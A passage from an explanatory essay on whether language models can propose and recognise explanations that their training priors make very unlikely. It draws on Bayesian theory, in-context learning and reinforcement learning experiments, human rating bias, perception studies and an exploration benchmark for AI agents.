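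The learner therefore can't ignore the catch-all just because its prior is small. Before the tests, the inspector might reasonably have been 99% sure that her list was complete. However, the system has no rule for when to look for a new hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave that decision to separate model checks and say only that the search will typically follow a result that every current hypothesis made very improbable.

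Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that open-mindedness can also remove the learner's guarantee of reaching the truth, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the learner is already considering this hypothesis. New hypotheses keep arriving, each made to fit all the past flips perfectly and each predicting that the next flip will certainly be tails. After ten typical flips, the exact sequence has a probability of about 0.04 under the true hypothesis and 1 under the newest one. A prior of one in 200 is then enough to give the newest hypothesis a posterior of over 10%. If such hypotheses never stop arriving, the learner's forecasts may never settle on the truth.

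Their solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for data that existed when someone proposed it, and to limit the total prior available for new hypotheses. Only later data can then raise the hypothesis's probability. This protects the learner from explanations made to fit the existing data, but it also excludes the inspector's best evidence. She would have to run a new test, such as dipping a strip in clean water. The rule seems good for a language model that has just invented an explanation for an anomaly, since it can invent explanations with almost no effort. The rule is harder to apply to a single event that nobody can repeat, because there may be no later data.

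### Does pretraining confine a model to its training tasks?

If in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the concepts in the training text, a concept that never appeared there might have a prior of zero. This is hard to test in language models because nobody can list everything in their training data, so researchers have trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on artificial tasks they control completely.

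*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer on linear regression tasks. Each task had its own hidden set of eight weights, and each output was the weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The training tasks used a limited number of randomly drawn weight sets, and the test tasks used new ones.

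They compared it with two ideal learners. One is a Bayesian whose prior contains only the training tasks. It estimates the weights as an average of the training sets, giving the most influence to the ones that best fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ is the i-th training set of weights, Eᵢ is its total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. With few training tasks, this learner can't learn a new task however many examples it sees. The other learner is ridge regression, the best method if the weights can take any values and follow a normal distribution.

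With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the restricted Bayesian and did badly on new tasks. With more, it began to do better than that learner on new tasks, and with tens of thousands it closely matched ridge regression. The effect of training for longer on the same tasks depended on whether there were more of them than a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Below the threshold, longer training tied the transformer more closely to its training tasks. Above it, longer training made the transformer more like ridge regression, although this meant predicting its training data less well than it could have.

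This is good evidence that a model's hypothesis space can be larger than its training set. The threshold rose only modestly with the size of the problem, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight weights to about 2¹⁶ for 32. However, enlarging the smaller transformer raised its threshold, so a model with more capacity may need more varied training to avoid being confined to the tasks it has seen.

Those new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, defined by ten weights, and they trained only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. Transformers trained on a narrow range failed outside it. Those trained on a range of about 120 degrees or more did equally well in every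 direction, including almost exactly opposite the centre of the training range. A Bayesian with the training range as its prior could at best choose the nearest direction inside that range.

The threshold is demanding, because in ten dimensions the directions within 120 degrees of a fixed one make up about 94% of the total. With noisy data the threshold rose to about 135 degrees, or 99% of directions. The transformers did learn to work on directions outside their training data, but these were a small share of the total. On tasks like those they were trained on, the narrowly trained models needed fewer examples than a general method such as least squares, as one would expect from a strong prior that is correct.

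Other follow-ups suggest that the effect of diversity is fairly general. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the threshold remains when the training tasks are not spread evenly in all directions, and that it doesn't depend on the test tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on diverse tasks can succeed in regions that had zero probability in training, and finds the same in transformers such as GPT-2.

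### When more training narrows a model

The ability to handle new tasks may be temporary. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained transformers on documents made of random words. Each document had one of D topics, and a topic was simply a set of probabilities for the K words in the vocabulary. A model can predict the next word in two ways. It can memorise the topics and work out which one it is reading, or it can count the words so far and estimate

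P(next word is a) = (count of a + 1) / (t + K)

after t words. Counting works equally well for a topic that the model has never seen.

The counting method is simpler, and when there were enough topics, the transformers learned it first. With 512 topics and 32 words, their predictions on both old and new topics improved early in training. Then they memorised the old topics, and their predictions kept improving on those but got worse on new ones. With only 32 topics and 64 words, the final model did worse on a new topic than it would have by giving every word the same probability.

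Cagnetta and Christensen calculate how much data this takes. For an ideal learner with N documents of T words, the average remaining disadvantage compared with knowing the topics exactly is about

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

nats per word. With 512 topics, 32 words and documents of 128 words, it falls to 0.01 nats after about 6,200 documents. The transformers specialised on the same scale. More topics delay this, so the period in which the model can handle new ones gets longer.

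This is in tension with the earlier result, in which Raventós and colleagues saw no loss of generality above their threshold, even when they trained a small transformer four times as long. Cagnetta and Christensen argue that a sufficiently flexible and well-trained model must eventually specialise, because that is the best way to predict its training data. Something in how transformers learn may have kept the regression models from specialising above the threshold, or they may just have needed far more training to do so. Whether a language model specialises depends on how the amount of training text compares with the variety of things it describes, and nobody knows how to measure that variety.

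### New values and new forms of law

In the regression experiments, every new task was still linear, so it had only the smallest grade of novelty, a new value in a known kind of law. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested new forms of law. They trained transformers on two families of functions, such as straight lines and sine waves, and showed them examples from one or the other. The models identified the right family and made nearly optimal predictions.

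They then showed the models a weighted sum of a line and a sine wave. When one part dominated, the predictions were reasonable, because a line or a sine wave alone was nearly right. When both parts contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't follow the examples. The models also failed on sine waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range. These failures are worse than the misspecification theorems describe, because a Bayesian with the same two families would have settled on the closest line or sine wave.

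The training in this experiment was varied within each family but included only two families. A transformer trained on thousands of families might learn to handle new ones, just as the regression models learned to handle new weights. If so, a language model, which has read about many kinds of laws, would be in a much better position. Raventós and colleagues suggest something similar for language but caution that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks or count them.

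These small transformers also had to make each prediction directly from the examples. A language model can write down a formula it has never seen, calculate what the formula predicts and compare that with the data. It may therefore handle a new kind of law badly when it predicts directly but well when it reasons in writing. It can then consider any hypothesis it can be led to write, but in practice it is limited to the explanations it proposes, and reinforcement learning may widen or narrow that range.

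## Whether a model can propose the idea that would explain the anomaly

If a language model never proposes the true explanation for the zero-resistance reading, that explanation stays inside the catch-all hypothesis, where evidence can't favour it. Reinforcement learning can make the model more likely to propose an explanation than it was after pretraining. How much it can help a very unlikely idea depends on the reward, any penalty for departing from the pretrained model, and above all whether the model ever proposes the idea during training.

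### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring answers, often with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If y is an answer, r(y) its reward, π0 the starting model and π the model in training, developers then maximise

average r(y) under π − β D(π‖π0)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is then

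π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the short proof. The quantity to maximise equals β log Z − β D(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. The odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the right explanation of the anomaly earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and the starting model proposes the right explanation once in 10¹² attempts.

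| β | Factor by which the odds rise | Final odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 1 to 45 million |
| 0.04 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1 to 14 |
| 0.03 | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 300 to 1 |

A modest change in one setting therefore decides whether the idea remains out of reach or becomes the model's usual answer.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's output layer normally gives every possible text some positive probability. The pretrained prior over texts is therefore near-dogmatic at worst, meaning that it may give a text a very low starting probability but not zero. A starting probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, as it does for a learner that breaks the condition of absolute continuity.

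The comparison with Bayes' rule has limits, because a reward isn't an observation of nature. The model learns to produce whatever earns the reward, which means true explanations if the reward comes from a test that only they pass, but highly rated ones if it comes from people's ratings. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. Many developers leave out the penalty. If training always reached its optimum, a model trained that way would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small that answer's prior was.

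### Why rare ideas go unrewarded

Training often falls far short of that optimum because it can reward only the answers that the model actually produces. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and attempt i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant. The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt or away from it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain what follows if every attempt fails. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing about that problem. An idea with a probability of 10⁻¹² has only one chance in 100,000 of appearing even once in ten million attempts.

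How rare is too rare? Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in a setting that resembles a small laboratory anomaly. They trained small transformers from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew the prior exactly. In each game a player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The familiar tool, a key, normally works 80% of the time. In a changed world it never works, and another tool, a hammer, does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the world has changed is

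v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

where v is how often it changes. If v is 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The player should switch tools once it passes about 44%, which means after two failures.

Before reinforcement learning, the models divided their choices much as a Bayesian would divide belief, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After training, the figures were 10% and 77%. Training made the models more decisive in both directions and did not simply strengthen the habit of using the key, even though the key earns most of the rewards.

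The result changed when the pretraining games seldom showed a player switching at the right time. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 of the decisions made after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in one in 232 or fewer. Training even cut the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

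The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the hammer and win. If each attempt does this with probability p, and training uses G groups of N attempts, that number is

G × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

A run had an even chance of learning the switch after about 35 such groups, and a 90% chance after about 80. Longer training therefore worked in some cases that had looked hopeless. When the switch had a probability of one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the original budget. If the threshold of 35 also applied to an idea with a probability of 10⁻¹², training in groups of eight would need more than four trillion groups. The threshold varies with the model and the settings, but not by nearly enough to make this practical.

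In the successful runs, the model also learned to switch across different obstacles. In most runs, it learned to switch for either all nine tested obstacles or none. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for an obstacle on which the model had never tried the alternative during training. A model might learn from ordinary cases to give up an explanation that keeps failing, and then do the same when it meets a new kind of anomaly. In the game, however, the hammer was always lying next to the chest, whereas a scientist often has to think of the alternative first.

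### Whether training extends a model's reach

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets larger models solve problems that were previously beyond them. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, a single attempt probably won't show that it can, but 1,000 attempts probably will.

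Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had many attempts. In one case, training raised success on new mathematics problems from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt, but lowered it from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256. On a set of 30 competition problems, the starting model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The researchers also read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in another set. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the results.

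Yue and colleagues argue that the pretrained prior both helps and limits training. Without it, a model would almost never find a sensible answer among all possible texts, so it would earn no rewards to learn from, but the prior also means that nearly all the sensible answers the model tries are ones that pretraining already favoured. They also tried a penalty with β = 0.001. Taken literally, the formula for the optimum would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overcome almost any prior. Yet adding this penalty left single-attempt success about the same and considerably reduced success with 128 attempts. The answers a model tries during training evidently matter much more than where the optimum lies.

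Wu and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts per question and recorded which questions each version could solve. A model trained with ProRL, a method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Many apparent gains disappeared with more attempts. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was right 96% of the time at the first attempt, against 12% for its starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its advantage up to the largest number of attempts tested. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result in school mathematics. Training corrected a small model's answers to 29 problems, but the untrained model could already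 solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

ProRL also periodically replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current one. In the formula, this turns the latest posterior into a new prior. With β = 0.1, three complete rounds would each multiply the odds by about 22,000, for a total factor of roughly 10¹³. That is enough to make an idea that started at 10⁻¹² the model's usual answer, but only if the model produces the idea during the first round.

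Other studies report that training does extend the range of problems a model can solve, though the gains are often small or depend on outside help. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions through a series of searches, each depending on the result of the last. Of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the starting model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the gain could be due to chance.

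Cai and colleagues obtained a larger effect. Their method raised the starting models' success rate within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. However, they first trained the models on a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the models' ability, and no one has such solutions for an undiscovered law.

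New combinations of familiar skills are an intermediate case. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to chain three to five algebra problems together, but only if earlier training had included some chains of two. Without those examples, it made no progress even though it could solve each part. *Select and Improve* notes that another group found the opposite. *OMEGA* (2025) tested mathematics problems that required a qualitatively new strategy, and reports success rates close to zero on most of them after training.

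Some of the disagreement may come from stopping training too early. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training runs on programming tasks in which the success rate stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly, which it interprets as the discovery of new procedures. The results of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that the rise could instead come when rare successes have appeared often enough to be reinforced. These interpretations are compatible, since a procedure that a model once produced by accident and now uses reliably is new for practical purposes.

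Changing only a few decisions may also be enough to reach a different solution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the untrained model favour its most likely solutions more strongly gave no consistent benefit on these problems. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so borrowing a few decisions reduced variety less than full training did.

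The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training mainly sharpens abilities a model already shows, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what it can do. This is probably right, because a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually look impossible in a test that allows only 256, yet long training may still make it routine. Most of these experiments also used small models, and a stronger model presumably gives many good ideas a higher starting probability. If an idea has almost no starting probability, the model needs other help to reach it, such as a teacher or a new experimental result in its context that makes the idea easier to think of.

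### How human ratings favour familiar ideas

When no program can check an answer, developers often rely on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer text that seems familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls this typicality bias. A simple way to describe it is to assume that a rater's score is

r(y) = q(y) + α log π0(y)

where q(y) is the real quality of the answer and log π0(y) stands for its familiarity. Putting this score into the formula for the best model gives

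π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(y)/β)

The bias therefore raises the prior to a power greater than 1, which makes unlikely answers more unlikely.

Suppose again that an idea has a starting probability of 10⁻¹², and that its quality is 1 point higher than that of a familiar answer with a probability close to 1. With β = 0.04 and no bias, training would multiply the idea's odds by 7 × 10¹⁰. Even a bias of α = 0.02 reduces this factor to about 72,000. When α is about 0.036, raters score the two answers equally, so training leaves the odds unchanged. When α is higher, raters prefer the familiar answer, and training makes the better one even rarer. The bias could therefore remove an idea that almost nobody has written down, even though it would hardly affect a choice between two answers with similar starting probabilities.

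Scientists show a similar preference when they judge hypotheses in their own fields. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took research questions from recent preprints and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated the hypotheses for their own papers on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

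How probable scientists found a hypothesis was the best predictor of their willingness to pursue it, with a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they considered these less novel. These preferences are reasonable for someone with a limited budget, but if developers used scientists' willingness as a reward, they would train models to propose ideas that scientists already find likely.

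Models that reason before answering proposed hypotheses as varied as those of the papers' authors, while models without this step tended to converge on similar ones. The models differed most clearly from the authors in how often they hypothesised that an expected effect is absent. Authors did this in 0.8% of papers, and every model did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Such hypotheses can resolve an anomaly, as when physicists explained the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether by dropping the idea of an ether.

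Bao and colleagues suspect that the publishing system is partly the cause, because journals print few negative findings, so models are trained on few. It is unclear whether human ratings contribute, since models without later training didn't consistently propose more hypotheses of this kind. The authors also had preliminary results and experience that the models lacked, but the gap remained when the models received more background or could search the web.

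Replacing human raters with models doesn't solve the problem. The models that Bao and colleagues used as judges gave nearly every hypothesis a moderately high score. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored the AI hypotheses 6.67 for novelty and the authors' 4.36 on a nine-point scale. The human ratings have a different weakness, because the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI. None of these ratings measures whether a hypothesis is true.

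### Facts seen once in training

The pretraining data also affect how readily a model produces anything new. Uzunoglu and colleagues, who found that models trained on more once-seen facts made more discoveries, derived limits on the rate. Let μ be the share of training examples that contain a fact seen only once, a and b the lowest and highest chance that a plausible new statement is true, and ρ the fraction of the model's new statements that fall outside the plausible set. If the model is well calibrated and the dataset is large, the expected share of its output that consists of new truths lies roughly between

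a(1 − ρ)μ and bμ

For example, if μ is 0.2, a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, between 1% and 10% of its statements should be new truths. Nobody can measure a and b well for a real science, so the formula is more useful for understanding what matters than for making forecasts.

Further experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. Discoveries still increased with once-seen facts when the variety of the training data stayed the same. Giving the models more time to reason produced more discoveries overall but didn't remove the effect. Training three or five times on the same data did remove it, apparently because the models became poorly calibrated. This repetition helped models whose data contained few once-seen facts and harmed those whose data contained many. Once-seen facts also increased false statements along with discoveries on questions similar to the training data.

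A developer who removes rare facts to reduce errors could therefore also reduce discoveries. But a model can find chemical formulas and DNA changes like those in the tests by extending familiar patterns, so the results are weak evidence of how likely it is to invent a new concept.

### Mathematical results that went against expectation

The best evidence that models can go beyond accepted opinion comes from mathematics. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can do substantially better. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that many researchers expected the true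 value to be 2. The model had presumably encountered that expectation many times in the text it learned from.

On the same day, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Gil Kalai (2026) discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*. The conjecture concerns flat-sided shapes in many dimensions. It held that any two corners of such a shape are connected by a path of edges whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sides.

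These results refute the claim that a model trained on human text can only repeat what people already expect. They are weaker evidence about near-dogmatic priors, because mathematicians regarded an exponent of 2 as a good guess, not established knowledge. A learner that gave it a probability of 95% would still give 5% to the alternatives, which is 50 billion times more than the 10⁻¹² in the earlier example. The possible answers were also known from the start. The exponent had to be either 2 or something larger, and nobody had proved which.

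Any model would probably have been very unlikely to write the proof itself in one attempt. But a model can build an unlikely text from steps that are each fairly likely. If a proof requires 40 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, its chance of getting them all right in one attempt is about 10⁻¹². If it can check each choice before making the next, it needs only about 80 tries in total. A model working on a real proof gets less feedback than this, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. But even partial feedback can help a model find a solution it would almost never produce in one attempt.

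### Why a proof checker makes recognition easier

Once a system has proposed a proof, a checker such as Lean can verify that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The checker has no prior about the answer, so it accepts a valid proof however surprising the theorem is. A bug in the checker or a misstated theorem could still cause a mistake, but people can inspect the statement and run a second checker, so an error is extremely unlikely to persist. The likelihood ratio in favour of a checked result can therefore be large enough to overcome almost any prior against it.

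This also makes unreliable proposals useful. Suppose a model proposes the right idea once in 10,000 attempts. In 30,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of proposing it at least once, and a proof checker will reject the wrong ideas. Now suppose each idea needs a laboratory test instead, which detects every right idea but also passes 1% of wrong ones. The same 30,000 attempts would yield about three right ideas and 300 false alarms. A second test with the same error rate would reduce the false alarms to about three, provided its errors were independent of the first test's.

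The difference also affects training. A checker gives a strange proof the same reward as a familiar one, so typicality bias doesn't enter the reward, and reinforcement learning can make an approach more likely after it succeeds once by accident. A laboratory could in principle reward ideas by the results of experiments, but it can't afford to run 30,000 of them for one anomaly. Somebody has to choose a few ideas to test, and will usually choose those that already seem probable.

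## Noticing an anomaly and choosing to pursue it

A laboratory that can test only a few ideas also has to decide which observations are worth explaining. The zero-resistance reading can't change a model's beliefs if the model overlooks it among thousands of ordinary readings, or notices it but doesn't pursue it. A strong prior can cause either failure. It also influences which measurements the model makes, so the model may never collect the data that would contradict a wrong belief.

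### Trick playing cards

People can misreport something unexpected even when they look straight at it. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students five playing cards each. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second, or until the student identified it correctly twice in a row.

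The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards at one second. All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as an ordinary one, for example calling the red six of spades a six of hearts. Half of them saw a red trick card as a compromise colour, such as purple. These compromise colours resemble the estimate of the learner with normal errors and a normal prior centred on 0, which was 5 after a reading of 10.

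At the shortest exposures, the mistake is reasonable. If a student expects one spade in 10,000 to be red, and a glimpse favours red by 20 to 1, the odds are still 500 to 1 that the spade is black. Persistent errors are harder to defend, such as when one student called the black three of hearts a three of spades 44 times in a row. Bruner and Postman thought the greatest obstacle was a first guess that had received a little confirmation, which the similar shapes of hearts and spades easily provide.

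A little experience with trick cards made students much faster at recognising them. Students who had seen only normal cards needed an average of 420 milliseconds for their first trick card. After one trick card they needed 230 for the next, and after two or three they needed 84. (These averages seem too high to fit the overall figure of 114, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.) The students still knew that spades are normally black, but they had learned that spades in this experiment might not be.

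Psychologists dispute whether expectation changed what the students saw or only what they said. Kempen, Hermans and colleagues replaced the gradually lengthening exposures with a forced choice, and the compromise colours disappeared. They concluded that expectation affects only the response. FORRT's *ON THE PERCEPTION OF INCONGRUITY*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. It records the outcome as mixed and quotes Horner and Tung as finding no resistance to incongruity. The same question arose with the models that counted three stripes on a four-stripe logo. A researcher may be able to recover an anomaly from a system's records if the system registered it but left it out of its report, but must go back to the raw data if the system never registered it.

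### How a wrong belief directs attention

Some errors last for years although the evidence against them is freely available. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains this with an economic model of a person who attends only to information that her current theory makes useful. One example is a patient who often takes a cold medicine that doesn't work. She is unsure how fast she recovers with it, so she keeps track of those colds, but not of the others, because she thinks she already knows that she recovers slowly without it.

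Suppose she recovers within three days from 60% of her colds, with or without the medicine, but believes that the rate without it is 20%. She tracks only the colds she treats with it, sees a 60% rate, and concludes that the medicine triples her chance of a quick recovery. If she also tracked 20 untreated colds and found 12 quick recoveries, that result would favour the true rate over her estimate by about 2,000 to 1.

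To decide whether such a belief will eventually collapse, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use the ratio

P(noticed data | true theory) / P(noticed data | current theory)

If the ratio grows without limit, the person eventually discovers her error; otherwise, the error is "attentionally stable". The patient's ratio stays close to 1 because her theory predicts the tracked colds as well as the truth does.

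Data collected for another purpose can still expose an error. A man who believes in a false baldness cure will eventually notice that he keeps buying it but never needs shampoo. Someone who takes an ineffective cold remedy gets no such hint, because colds always end. If she had been less sure about how her colds would go untreated, she would have tracked them and discovered her mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also show that ignoring something important tends to be a more stable error than tracking something useless, since a person who tracks a useless distinction can see that it makes no difference. An automated laboratory that records resistance only at temperatures where its theory allows superconductivity would make the more stable error of ignoring something important.

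In their model, the person gives the truth a probability of zero. They note that if she gave it any positive probability, she would discover it in the long run, but only because the model lets her attend to anything that might be useful. In practice, attending to something takes time. Suppose a follow-up measurement takes a day, and a confirmed superconductor is worth 1,000 days of ordinary work. The first zero reading favours the effect by 50 to 1. A learner that started with odds of 1 to 1,000 now gives the effect a probability of almost 5%, so pursuing it could be worth up to 48 days. A learner that started at 1 to a million now gives it one chance in 20,000, so pursuing it is worth at most a twentieth of a day. That is less than the day the measurement takes, so the learner stops.

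Four independent measurements would have overcome those odds of 1 to a million, but this learner makes only one. A near-dogmatic prior can therefore be as permanent as a prior of zero if the learner has to use its own resources to gather evidence.

### Actions that an agent never tries

An agent can get stuck in this way even with unlimited time. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. They call the prior that traps it "dogmatic", even though it rules out no computable environment.

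Choose any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as never measuring resistance above a certain temperature. Now imagine an environment, ν, that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives it no reward ever again once it breaks the rule. If ξ is the agent's original mixture of all environments, Leike and Hutter's new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. After rescaling, the agent gives the trap ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). While the agent obeys the rule, ν and ξ predict exactly the same observations. The likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so experience never changes the agent's belief in the trap.

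If rewards lie between 0 and 1, breaking the rule is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure of the trap and values breaking the rule at 0.0099 or less. It will obey as long as it expects an average future reward above 0.01 from obeying. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because the agent learns to predict the results of what it does, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

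The proof deliberately builds the prior around the rule, and nobody has shown that a language model has a prior like this. But an agent can be deterred without expecting a catastrophe. In the example of the follow-up measurement, expecting a wasted day was enough.

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter mention adding a separate exploration component, which could resemble an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, the agent would ignore the trap about once in a hundred draws, and might then break the rule and find that nothing bad happened. If the trap were real, the agent would lose all its future rewards. Exploration is therefore much easier to justify for a resistance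 measurement, which can waste at most some time and a sample, than for an experiment that could do lasting harm.

### Exploring a room with altered physics

Most tests of whether AI can find an unfamiliar law tell it to look for one. Yang and colleagues left out that instruction in LongChang, a test published in October 2026. They placed 12 language models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and asked them only to explore freely and report what they learned. The models could push, throw, hold and release objects, and build devices such as pendulums and weighing platforms. Each run lasted up to 100 turns.

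One scene followed ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 had one altered law. In one, heavier objects fell more slowly. In another, gravity rose and fell by 30% every six seconds, and in a third, balls swapped colours when they touched. A run counted as a discovery if the final report identified the law correctly and the recorded experiments supported all the report's claims. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each run met both criteria.

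OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, or 7 of 42. The other eleven models made none. The table gives percentages of runs for some of the models and the average number of turns they used.

| Model | Discovery | Law correct | Claims supported | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.7 | 19.0 | 97.6 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 92 |
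| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 19.0 | 11 |

The discovery rate understates how often models noticed something. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law almost as often as GPT-6 Astra, but all its reports also made claims that its experiments didn't support. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem of establishing too little. In one scene, it showed that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but not how the force changed with distance or whether other red balls would behave the same way.

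In another scene, a hidden force pushed the red ball north, and pushing or throwing any object switched the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball started to move by itself. It postponed the test, timed the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued with its original plan.

A firm belief in ordinary physics could explain why Gemini ignored the movement, but so could a general habit of finishing quickly. Gemini ended every run early, after 11 turns on average. GPT-6 Astra did too, and when Yang and colleagues raised its limit to 500 turns, it still stopped after about 41. Its discovery rate was 14.3%, compared with 16.7% in matching runs with the usual limit. This doesn't show that more exploration would be useless, because GPT-6 Astra didn't explore any more. However, Grok 4.7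 and GLM-5.3 used most of their turns and discovered nothing, so persistence alone isn't enough. Early stopping and a strong prior are also hard to separate, because an agent that expects nothing unusual has little reason to continue.

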